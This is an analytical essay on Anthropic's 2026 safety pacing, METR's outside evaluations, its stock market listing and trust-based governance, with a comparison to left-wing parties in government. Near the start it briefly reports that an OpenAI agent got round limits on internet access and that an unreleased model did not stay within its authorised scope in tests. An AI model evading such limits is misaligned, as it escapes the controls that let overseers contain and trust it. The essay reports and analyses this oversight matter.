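Altman's promise is the best evidence that Anthropic influenced a rival, because he adopted a specific idea within hours and said he was copying it. His wider agreement is weaker evidence, because OpenAI had already paused some training and called for compulsory national regulation before Amodei's essay appeared. Altman also said OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks. The attack on Hugging Face had alarmed both companies, and it probably explains more of OpenAI's caution than anything Amodei wrote.

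OpenAI paused more of its training later in September, after one of its agents got round limits on internet access. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up a flagship release because of its own test results rather than an agreement with competitors.

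The next day Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It does not limit the speed of development, which helps explain why Trump and Nvidia could sign it after rejecting a slowdown.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) credited the accord with advocating measures similar to his first step. He also welcomed a hotline that the American government had set up with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is a small part of his third step. The second step had made the least progress.

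### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic admitted its first embedded evaluators on 15 October. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are designed.

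METR is the only organisation in the top tier of a three-tier system. Groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. METR can also publish without permission, although Anthropic can require redactions in a few narrow, predefined categories. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

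These terms are better than those DeepMind's ethics board had in practice, since that board met once and published nothing. But the evaluators cannot stop a training run or a release, and there are only six of them for a company of about 5,300 employees. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and predicts that the evaluators will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

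By December, Mowshowitz had concluded in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given evaluators the full access it had promised, because both had trade secrets to protect. Anthropic invited METR in and could presumably ask it to leave. Amodei has since proposed a law requiring embedded evaluators, which would remove that weakness.

### METR's measurements

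METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was separate from the embedded arrangement and began before it. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and efficiency, and about 15 interviews with staff. METR published its findings on 5 November.

Its main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into a single number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

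Other ways of estimating the acceleration give different results:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Index, with unreleased models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | It covers tasks that are easy to check |
| Index, as Anthropic reported it with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times | It leaves out the newest unreleased models |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) | It relies on evidence the public cannot see |
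| Informal staff polls | About 12 times | Staff estimated their own productivity, not the company's progress |

METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people had answered them with little effort.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of it, though the estimate is very uncertain. On those figures, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution. AI was mostly assisting human researchers rather than doing research by itself, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

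The 1.9 figure could be too high. Models may improve faster on well-defined tests than on the messier work people want from them, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive. The figure could also understate future progress if AI takes over more of the research. METR found no shortage of data, computing power or new ideas that would clearly hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study, and its team members disagreed.

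The public cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's report, which is about 100 pages long. The terms let Anthropic redact anything that was not already public, a much wider right than it has over the embedded evaluators' work. METR could publish its general conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted material. METR also compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version, and ETV Bharat quotes METR's finding that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

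Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, did not dispute the main result and said METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions. He attributed the redactions to commercial sensitivity and the danger of helping other developers speed up. Both reasons may be sincere, but they lead to the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much for profit. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let officials check the evidence without giving it to competitors.

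### Influence or acceleration

Amodei can point to METR's work as a success for his strategy. Anthropic let an outside group measure something embarrassing and publish the result two weeks before its stock market listing. No other developer had given METR comparable data on this question. An outside campaigner could not have produced the study, and Anthropic could invite METR in only because it runs a frontier laboratory.

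In his second essay, Amodei describes another way Anthropic influences its rivals. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company's success and gives no examples that outsiders could check, but the mechanism is plausible because developers compete hard for a small number of researchers.

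Critics can reply that Anthropic asked others to slow down while it was speeding up. The Indian Express reports that the company completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October, the last of them in September or October. On 9 November, four days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, with improvements in coding and reasoning. Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting progress, so none of this broke a promise, but he made his appeal while his company was still doing much of what he was warning about.

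METR's figure of 1.9 makes it implausible that Anthropic's presence at the frontier had been slowing the field before late September. It does not prove that Anthropic ignored Amodei's appeal, because it covers a whole year and he wrote the essay near the end of it. A slowdown that began then would barely affect the figure.

Some readers dismissed the September essay as marketing for the listing. A warning that AI is becoming dangerously powerful can attract investors, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes the tension between asking for a slower pace and raising money to build faster. But a company interested only in its share price would probably not have asked for laws that could block its next model. Amodei himself admits a more serious problem. He wrote that a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but also speeds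 up the field by being ahead. In a footnote he added that a company can still set an example from behind, though a less powerful one. If that is right, Anthropic could have given up some of its lead without losing all its influence.

So far, Anthropic has done more to let outsiders see inside a frontier laboratory than to make any laboratory slow down.

### The promise of 19 November and the practice by December

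On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would pace training and release, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. He added that it would not give in to business or political pressure. Eleven days later, in the second essay, he described what the company was doing.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to protect the model's weights against theft and improve alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* adds that the company had postponed the general release of some advanced models because they did not meet its standards, and had limited its own use of one model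 while tests continued.

| Activity | What Anthropic restricted | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The next frontier model, from November to at least January | Smaller research projects |
| Release | General release of some advanced models | Sales of existing models |
| AI-assisted research | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones, for its first 14 days | Safety research with the new model, and all research with older ones |
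| Staff | More than 100 technical employees moved to safety and security work | Capability research by the remaining staff |

In February Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause when safeguards were not ready, and some critics doubted it would ever have kept the pledge. It has since delayed a model for much the same reason, though it was not obliged to. This counts in the company's favour, particularly as it had just gone public.

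Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, but it is small compared with the acceleration METR measured. Even if all progress at Anthropic stopped for six weeks, which it has not, a year at 1.9 times the old rate would still produce about 1.7 times as much progress as a year at the old rate.

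The 14-day wait is a much smaller restriction. Anthropic describes it as an experiment intended to give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the new model's advantage over it. If the new model would make them 10% faster, they lose less than a day and a half of work.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait far too short. He supposes that once AI can improve itself, it might need six more generations of models to reach extreme capabilities. Six such waits would total at most 84 days. Amodei wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, about five times as long, and a qualified agency could extend that. Over six generations, the required waits would total 12 to 18 months,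 close to the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the danger.

His legislative plan would also require independently audited risk assessments and tests, including for models that companies use only internally, and would let regulators block training as well as release. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company. He argues that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length without addressing how to control the officials who could shut it down, and that established companies would write the rules. Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon gives it reason to take the point about officials seriously.

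Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The company will make that judgement itself, though METR's evaluators can now publish their own view of it. Competition may make the decision harder, because each further week of delay would give Google and OpenAI more time to get ahead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

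## Anthropic's stock market listing and the trust that guards its mission

In January, Anthropic will decide for the first time as a listed company whether to extend its training delay. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. NPR reported that the company raised $81.3 billion, a record for a stock market listing, and another $26 billion in a private sale. Anthropic had spent five years taking ever larger sums from investors while trying to stop them from setting its aims. Its main defences are the Long-Term Benefit Trust and a special share that lets the founders outvote all other shareholders. These protect the company well against its investors but do less to restrain the founders.

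### Investors before the listing

By late 2023 Anthropic had raised about $7 billion from backers including Amazon and Google, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Its valuation then rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $350 billion that November, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). As part of the November deal, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025).

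When Anthropic published its prospectus, it had raised $141.1 billion. That included $30 billion from Google and $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's comparison of seven drafts of the prospectus. Anthropic created a class of shares without general voting rights for business partners like these. But a chip supplier has influence even without a vote, because Anthropic needs chips to train its models.

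Although Amodei had warned against letting authoritarian governments gain power through AI, he told staff in a memo that Anthropic would seek investment from the Persian Gulf. WIRED published the memo in July 2025. Amodei admitted that the investment would probably enrich dictators, but he thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He wanted purely financial investments that gave the investors no control. Two months after the memo was published, Anthropic listed the Qatar Investment Authority among the significant investors in its latest funding round.

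In the memo, Amodei extended the argument for building frontier AI in a way that gave Anthropic a reason to accept almost any investor who did not ask for control.

Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* that Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing on 1 June 2026, ahead of OpenAI. Anthropic (2026) announced the public filing on 26 October.

### Who elects the directors

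Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 and promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the company's outside lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, calls the design an attempt to "fine-tune the levers of corporate governance". In late 2023 the trust elected one of five directors. According to Anthropic, the trust's appointees became a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

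The trust has room for five trustees. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. The other members include Ben Bernanke, who used to run America's central bank, and the national security expert Richard Fontaine, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and the former dean in that title, joined in October. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. None of these four made his name in AI safety, which supports that view.

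Shareholders' powers depend on which of five classes of stock they own. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* sets them out:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other ordinary investors | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| F (one share) | The seven founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
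| N | Mainly business partners | None on general matters | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |

Anthropic states in its prospectus that the Class T directors make up a majority of the board. However, Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, explains that the trust does not have the same power over all of them. The board has seven seats:

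- The trust alone elects three directors and can remove them.
- Shareholders elect another three, so the founders' 50.1% decides who they are.
- The trust nominates the last director, but it can neither appoint nor remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

NPR reports four seats for the trust and three for the founders. This matches Ortutay's account if the seventh director counts as the trust's, but the founders can probably block the trust's choice for that seat. The trust therefore has three secure votes on a board where four make a majority.

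Nasdaq normally requires nominating committees to be independent of management, but it exempts a company if a single holder elects most of the directors, as the trust does at Anthropic. The company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, on the committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. She therefore has a say over the director who would complete the trust-elected majority.

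### The founders' share

Founder LLC has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Any four of them can direct the 50.1% vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Benjamin Mann, whom many people also count as a co-founder, is not a member. If the members cannot agree, their 50.1% is split in proportion to everyone else's votes.

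The share has no expiry date, and its voting power does not depend on how much of Anthropic the founders own. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report, notes that new share issues cannot dilute it either. The founders could sell most of their ordinary shares and still control every general vote. This frees them from the need to please investors, but they could also keep control with little of their own money at stake.

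The first confidential draft of the prospectus had no founders' share, according to The Legal 500. Under that draft, outside investors would have had much more say over the three directors whom the trust does not elect. The founders' share prevents a hostile investor from capturing those seats and gives the founders a dependable bloc on the board when they disagree with the trust.

Once most of the founders have gone and their share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms. Outsiders would then need more than one annual election to replace most of the shareholder-elected directors. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. The trust's influence is therefore likely to be greatest after most of the founders have left, which could be long after the most dangerous decisions.

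### How founders and staff could dissolve the trust

NPR reports that dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. Mowshowitz describes the founders as needing the employees' help to overrule the trust, though they could dissolve it without other shareholders if their 50.1% counted in that vote. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School similarly told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees and "neutralize their control rights". The employees' Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters, may exist partly to let employees help the founders do this.

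Requiring all seven founders to agree protects the trust, because one founder who sides with the trustees can block its dissolution. But the threat of dissolution could still influence the trustees, who know they could lose the trust if they oppose a united group of founders with loyal staff. OpenAI's directors were in a similar position in November 2023, when they could legally dismiss Sam Altman but could not keep the employees.

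### A dispute over a dangerous model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model. The trust's three directors want three more months of tests, while the founders and the three directors they elected want to release it now. The remaining director casts the deciding vote.

If that director votes with the trust's three, the board orders the delay by four votes to three. The board can also dismiss Dario Amodei if he refuses to carry out the order, although the trust can't dismiss him or any other employee. The founders can't use their 50.1% to remove the trust's three directors. They could persuade the trustees, threaten to resign, or try to dissolve the trust. If Mowshowitz is right, dissolving it would require them to win over the staff. A vote on dissolution might take longer than the delay, so the founders might wait for the delay to end instead.

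If the director votes with the founders, the board approves the release by four votes to three. The trustees can replace their own three directors, but that gives them no more votes. They cannot replace the director who sided with the founders without the nominating committee's consent. They can only object in public or order an outside review of a Risk Report, and neither would stop the release.

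Now suppose the founders want to wait and the trust's directors want to release the model, perhaps because it could help hospitals. If the deciding director supports the founders, the company waits. If not, the board can order the release by four votes to three, but the founders still run the company and know the model best, so the board might have to replace them to enforce the order. Few directors would overrule the people who built a model when they say it is unsafe. Outside shareholders cannot force a release, because the founders can outvote them.

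The founders' caution is therefore much more secure than the trust's. The decision to hold back Mythos did not test this difference, because the founders and the trust agreed on it. Anthropic's arrangement works well if the founders stay careful and only the investors are impatient, but it works badly if the founders become less cautious, which is when an independent guardian would be most useful.

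The board's makeup makes a clash less likely but harder to predict. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House, sit on a safety and risk committee that can examine a model before the full board votes. A well-informed committee might persuade the director with the deciding vote, and neither the trust nor the founders can be sure how that director will vote.

### What public benefit law adds

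Anthropic's stated purpose as a public benefit corporation is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law also requires its directors to consider the interests of people the company affects. Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley told Ortutay that directors of a public benefit corporation can turn down a high offer because they distrust the buyer. He contrasted this with Twitter, an ordinary company, whose directors would have breached their duty if they had refused Elon Musk's 2022 offer for that reason. Musk had offered far more than advisers thought Twitter was worth.

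The law allows Anthropic to be cautious but does little to require it. Only shareholders can sue the company for neglecting its purpose, and once it is listed they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Any rich investor could meet that condition, since $2 million is about 0.0002% of a company worth $1 trillion. The trust probably could not sue on this ground, because its one share has no economic value. Courts also tend to accept any informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest, as long as a reasonable person could have made it.

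A shareholder who sued would therefore find it hard to prove that Anthropic released a model too early. The company could point to the model's benefits for patients or programmers, or argue that a delay would help a less careful rival. Experts cited by Ortutay say Anthropic has wide freedom to decide how to measure its public benefit. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic is not controlled by a charity, so no state attorney general oversees its mission.

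The public benefit corporations that have already listed, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, offer little guidance because they are much smaller and their mistakes are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt its short-, medium- or long-term financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It also warned that it might delay or abandon opportunities in order to serve its public purpose. These warnings help protect Anthropic, because an investor who later complains that it put safety before profit will have trouble claiming to have been misled.

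But Mowshowitz identifies the core of the business plan in the same document as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic told investors in October that its survival depended on this, although Amodei had said publicly in September that the process needed careful pacing.

Both statements can be true, because a company may need a dangerous technology to survive. But together they mean that Anthropic's caution depends on what its rivals do. Mowshowitz, who found no promise to slow down unilaterally, also thought the company played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Companies usually avoid promises in a prospectus because shareholders can sue over misleading ones. Anthropic has since gone further than the prospectus by delaying its next model on its own, which suggests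 that its lawyers understated what its managers were willing to do.

The computing commitments leave Anthropic less room for choice. Mowshowitz put them at roughly $800 billion in October, and they had reached about $895 billion by the listing. That is more than 13 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. The commitments are more manageable because the payments are spread over many years and revenue has been growing very fast. Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. But it can meet its commitments only if that growth continues, which requires better models.

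### Employees' holdings

NPR puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, and each founder's stake at more than $20 billion. The average employee holds about $44 million in shares if the total excludes the founders, or at most about $17 million if it includes them and their stakes are subtracted. Early employees must own far more than recent ones.

This wealth is new. In 2025, when Anthropic had just over 800 employees, it let those who had worked there for at least two years sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. On the first day of the listing, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings. Most shareholders must wait 180 days to sell freely, though some can sell portions earlier, including after the company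 reports earnings.

Anthropic's next big safety decision comes in January, when it reviews its training delay. Many of the people who advise on that decision will still have most of their wealth in shares they cannot sell. Someone with $44 million in the company loses $4.4 million if the price falls by a tenth, and even an honest person in that position may find the arguments for going ahead a little more convincing. Tallarita expects the share price to react to safety decisions that hurt profits, so employees will be able to see their losses almost at once. Sarah Kreps of Cornell thinks that having so many multimillionaires will also "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes".

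Money can make people more independent too. An employee who has already sold $4 million of shares can afford to resign over a dangerous release, while a colleague with a mortgage and no savings may not be able to. Joe Benton and Jacob Coxon left before the listing, so some staff will act on their worries even when it costs them money. The pressure is probably greatest on people who hold valuable shares but cannot yet sell them.

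Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. The pledges leave the founders with less to gain personally from a higher share price, but founders who plan to spend billions on fighting disease can still tell themselves that a higher price saves lives. Organisations that hope to receive some of the money also have a reason not to criticise the company.

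### Etsy and Ben & Jerry's

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, went public in April 2015 with a reputation for putting its values first. It had a certificate from B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental performance, but it was an ordinary corporation with no trust and no special voting rights for its founders. Its shares nearly doubled on the first day and fell below the offer price within months. In May 2017 a hedge fund with about 2% of the shares publicly attacked its spending. Etsy replaced its chief executive, Chad Dickerson, and cut more than a fifth of its staff within two months. Later that year it gave up its certificate because keeping it would have required it to become a public benefit corporation.

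A hedge fund running a similar campaign at Anthropic could buy every Class A share on the market and still lose a general vote to the founders. But Etsy's directors gave way without losing a vote, because the share price was low and they thought the critics had a point about costs. Anthropic's founders could feel the same pressure if a fall in the share price made it harder to pay for computing or keep good researchers.

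Ben & Jerry's had a structure closer to Anthropic's trust. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the contract gave an independent board authority over the ice-cream maker's social mission, while Unilever chose the chief executive and controlled the finances. The board chose its own members and could sue the owner. The arrangement worked fairly quietly for about two decades, until the board decided in 2021 to stop sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever avoided the ban by selling the Israeli business to a local company. The board sued, failed to block the sale and settled. It sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of silencing it over the war in Gaza. In December 2025 Magnum, the ice-cream business that Unilever had spun off, introduced term limits that forced out the board's chair.

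Unilever defeated Ben & Jerry's independent board without abolishing it. Unilever controlled the business, so it could carry out the sale, and its successor, Magnum, later used its control of the eligibility rules to change the board's membership. Anthropic's trust is stronger than the Ben & Jerry's board in one way, because its directors vote on the whole business and can help dismiss the chief executive. But the founders' influence over the nominating committee resembles Magnum's use of eligibility rules, since in both cases the people under supervision help choose their supervisors.

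Guardians can also damage a mission by trying to enforce it. Fortune (2026) describes a paper that argues OpenAI's former directors did this when they dismissed Altman, lost, and left the company with fewer people who cared about safety. The criticism describes the result fairly, but guardians who took it as a general rule would never act, and so could not protect the mission. It does suggest that Anthropic's trustees should win over employees and the director in the deciding seat before they challenge the founders. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that the company wanted stability and did not want to fall apart.

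### Whether financial strength protects the mission

At the listing, Amodei argued that a stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". A rich company can refuse customers and investors that a company short of money would have to accept. Anthropic's break with the Pentagon supports his argument, since the company could afford to lose the contract, and so does the delay to its next model. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, which raised the total to about $239 billion, enough to survive a poor year.

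But that total covers only a little over a quarter of the computing commitments. Anthropic can withstand losing one customer or launching a model a few months late, and it can keep selling its existing models in the meantime. It may not be able to stop improving them for two years while rivals continue, because customers could leave and it would still have to pay for computing. As the company's plans grow, it needs more money to stay independent.

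Going public also brings more scrutiny, which Gadinis thinks could matter as much as the formal structure. Anthropic now has to report its finances regularly, and investors and journalists will ask questions that it may find awkward to ignore. Between early drafts of its prospectus, for example, the company deleted a boast about "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history" and added caveats to its revenue figures. It apparently made these changes because officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, had objected, but nobody checks its claims about benefiting humanity as carefully.

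Private investors had already supplied $141 billion, so Anthropic could probably have stayed private for some time. It would then have had less money for computing, and its employees would have had fewer chances to sell their shares, which might have driven some of them to rivals. It would, however, have avoided a daily share price that lets everyone see how much money caution loses. The founders accepted that pressure because their special share protects them from the investors who set the price, though they still need to pay for the next generation of chips.

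## Socialist and green parties in government

The founders of safety-motivated developers expect to change a powerful industry more than it changes them. Left-wing parties made a similar bet when they entered governments whose basic arrangements they wanted to replace. Most became more moderate. Scholars still disagree about why, and each explanation suggests a different way to protect an organisation's aims.

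### Why radical parties moderate

The sociologist Robert Michels published the classic account in 1911, after studying Germany's Social Democratic Party. A large party needs full-time officials and specialist leaders. They acquire skills that ordinary members lack, and their jobs and standing depend on the party's survival, so they steer it away from anything that might endanger it. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy. It can happen without the party winning power, and the Social Democrats had never governed Germany when he wrote.

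The Marxist historian Ralph Miliband put more weight on what happens in office, as Tiratelli (2024) describes in *Deradicalization and the Experience of Governing*. He argued that Labour politicians in Britain left trade unions and party committees for government departments, and gradually adopted the departments' habits and assumptions. The Labour government of 1929 set up a committee of economic advisers that included John Maynard Keynes and the union leader Ernest Bevin, but senior ministers still listened more to industrialists and Treasury officials. Miliband thought these ministers had come to see the world as Treasury officials did, rather than simply betrayed their supporters, and a minister at the War Office might have absorbed quite different ideas.

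Other scholars attribute this moderation to causes outside the party. As the manual working class shrank, socialist parties needed middle-class votes and changed their programmes to win them. On this view a party moderates whether or not it governs, though Tiratelli finds little evidence that moving right brings lasting gains. Revolutionary socialists such as Rosa Luxemburg argued that a government depends for tax revenue on the capitalist economy that a socialist party wants to replace, so reforms that damage business cannot last.

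If Michels is right, stronger internal democracy might protect a party's aims. If Miliband is right, ministers need advisers and colleagues from outside the state. Neither remedy helps much if the real constraint is money, because the party needs another source of money.

### The test on parties from 1945 to 2021

Tiratelli tested Miliband's theory on 37 left-wing parties in western Europe, all of which had governed at some point. The data cover 473 election campaigns by these parties between 1945 and 2021.

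He measured radicalism through manifestos, using an international dataset whose coders split each manifesto into statements and sort them by subject. He counted approving and critical statements about the armed forces and about the constitution. He also counted approving statements about orthodox economics, such as cutting deficits, and about workers and trade unions. These separate counts are more informative than a single left-right score because Miliband expected parties to learn different lessons from different parts of the state.

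The method works in four steps:

1. Take a party that has entered government since the last election.
2. Find left-wing parties that fought an election from opposition at around the same time and had the same record in and out of office over the previous three elections.
3. Give more weight to those with a similar share of the vote and a similar earlier position on the left-right scale.
4. Subtract the average change in their manifestos from the change in the governing party's manifesto.

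To use invented figures, if orthodox economics rose from 2% to 6% of the governing party's manifesto, and from 2% to 3% among the comparison parties, the estimated effect of governing would be three percentage points. Tiratelli made 59 such comparisons. In one, he compared Luxembourg's socialists, who had governed for five years before the 1989 election, with four parties from Finland, Iceland and Portugal.

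Parties that had governed wrote more approvingly about the armed forces, the constitution and orthodox economics, and less about workers and unions. Each shift was about half a standard deviation. If manifesto scores followed a bell curve, that would move a mid-ranked party above roughly 69% of the others. Critical statements about the armed forces and the constitution did not change significantly.

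The average hides large differences between parties. After a period in coalition, Iceland's far-left People's Alliance went from 0.4 standard deviations below the average on orthodox economics to 3.4 above it. Belgium's socialists moved the other way on defence, and their approval of the armed forces fell from 2.5 standard deviations above the average to 0.7 below it after four years in government.

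### Whether governing itself is the cause

Tiratelli's checks make a coincidence unlikely. Future spells in government had no apparent effect on earlier manifestos, and neither did spells assigned at random. Liberal, conservative and Christian democratic parties showed no similar shift after governing, which counts against the idea that any party writes more favourably about the state once it has a record to defend. Parties that had governed were also no closer to the average voter than those that had not, so trying to win votes does not easily explain the difference.

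But a party might moderate to be let into government. Thomeczek, in *Do European left-wing populists in government become more moderate?*, raises this possibility about Germany's Die Linke, which uses more populist language in the states where it is in opposition. He also cites research on Spain's Podemos, which accepted the limits of the country's constitution before joining a coalition in 2020. Tiratelli's matching accounts for a party's position at the previous election, but it cannot rule out that the party changed direction between then and taking office.

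The evidence for Miliband's mechanism is weaker than the evidence that governing matters. Tiratelli found no significant difference between parties that governed alone and those in coalitions, and concluded that parties were absorbing the state's ideas, not just compromising with partners. But with only 59 comparisons, he could easily have missed a difference. He also did not observe ministers changing their minds. Ministers may instead have learned facts about the budget that would have persuaded anyone, or moderates may have won promotion.

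Matching parties on four earlier elections instead of three gave similar estimates, but they were no longer statistically significant, partly because the sample was smaller. The study also covers only one electoral cycle, so it cannot show how long the change lasts. An effect of half a standard deviation is meaningful, but voters, the economy and other factors still account for much of European socialism's transformation.

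### What Syriza promised

Syriza, a Greek coalition of radical left groups, won about 4% of the vote before the debt crisis of 2010. The crisis discredited the two main parties, which had agreed to severe spending cuts in return for loans from the International Monetary Fund and European institutions. Greece's economy shrank by almost a quarter between 2008 and 2013.

In September 2014 Syriza published its plan for office, *The Thessaloniki Programme*, which called for a European conference to write off most of the public debt. The party also promised free electricity and meals for poor households, a higher minimum wage, and 300,000 jobs. It pledged to start replacing the creditors' programme in its first days in power, "before and regardless of the negotiation outcome".

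Syriza estimated that its plan would cost €11.4 billion and listed €12 billion in funding. About €3 billion was to come from a bank rescue fund financed by the creditors' loans, and another €3 billion from European development and employment funds. Half the money was therefore to come from Europe, even though the plan was supposed to go ahead whatever the creditors said.

Syriza had not decided what to do if the creditors refused. *The Decline of Greece's Syriza* (Brown, 2025) draws on 20 interviews with party figures and activists. A senior member recalls the party's leader, Alexis Tsipras, arguing that he could carry out a left-wing programme inside the EU, and Panagiotis Lafazanis, who led the party's left wing, disagreeing. The member now thinks the campaign, which told voters that hope was coming, should have prepared them for a struggle.

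### How the creditors' hold on the banks worked

Syriza won 36.3% of the vote on 25 January 2015 and formed a coalition with the Independent Greeks, a nationalist party that also opposed the bailouts. The new government reached the limits of its power within ten days.

A bank that is losing deposits can borrow cash from the central bank by pledging bonds as security. The European Central Bank (ECB) normally refuses bonds with very low credit ratings, but it had made an exception for Greece. On 4 February it withdrew the exception because it could no longer assume that Greece would complete its bailout programme (ECB, *Eligibility of Greek bonds used as collateral in Eurosystem monetary policy operations*, 2015). Greek banks without other security then had to rely on emergency loans from Greece's central bank, and the ECB capped those loans.

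The Greek government agreed in February 2015 not to reverse earlier reforms while talks with its creditors continued. The talks had failed by late June, when Tsipras called a referendum on the creditors' terms. On 28 June the ECB froze the ceiling on emergency lending to Greek banks at its level from two days earlier (*ELA to Greek banks maintained at its current level*, 2015). The government closed the banks and limited cash withdrawals.

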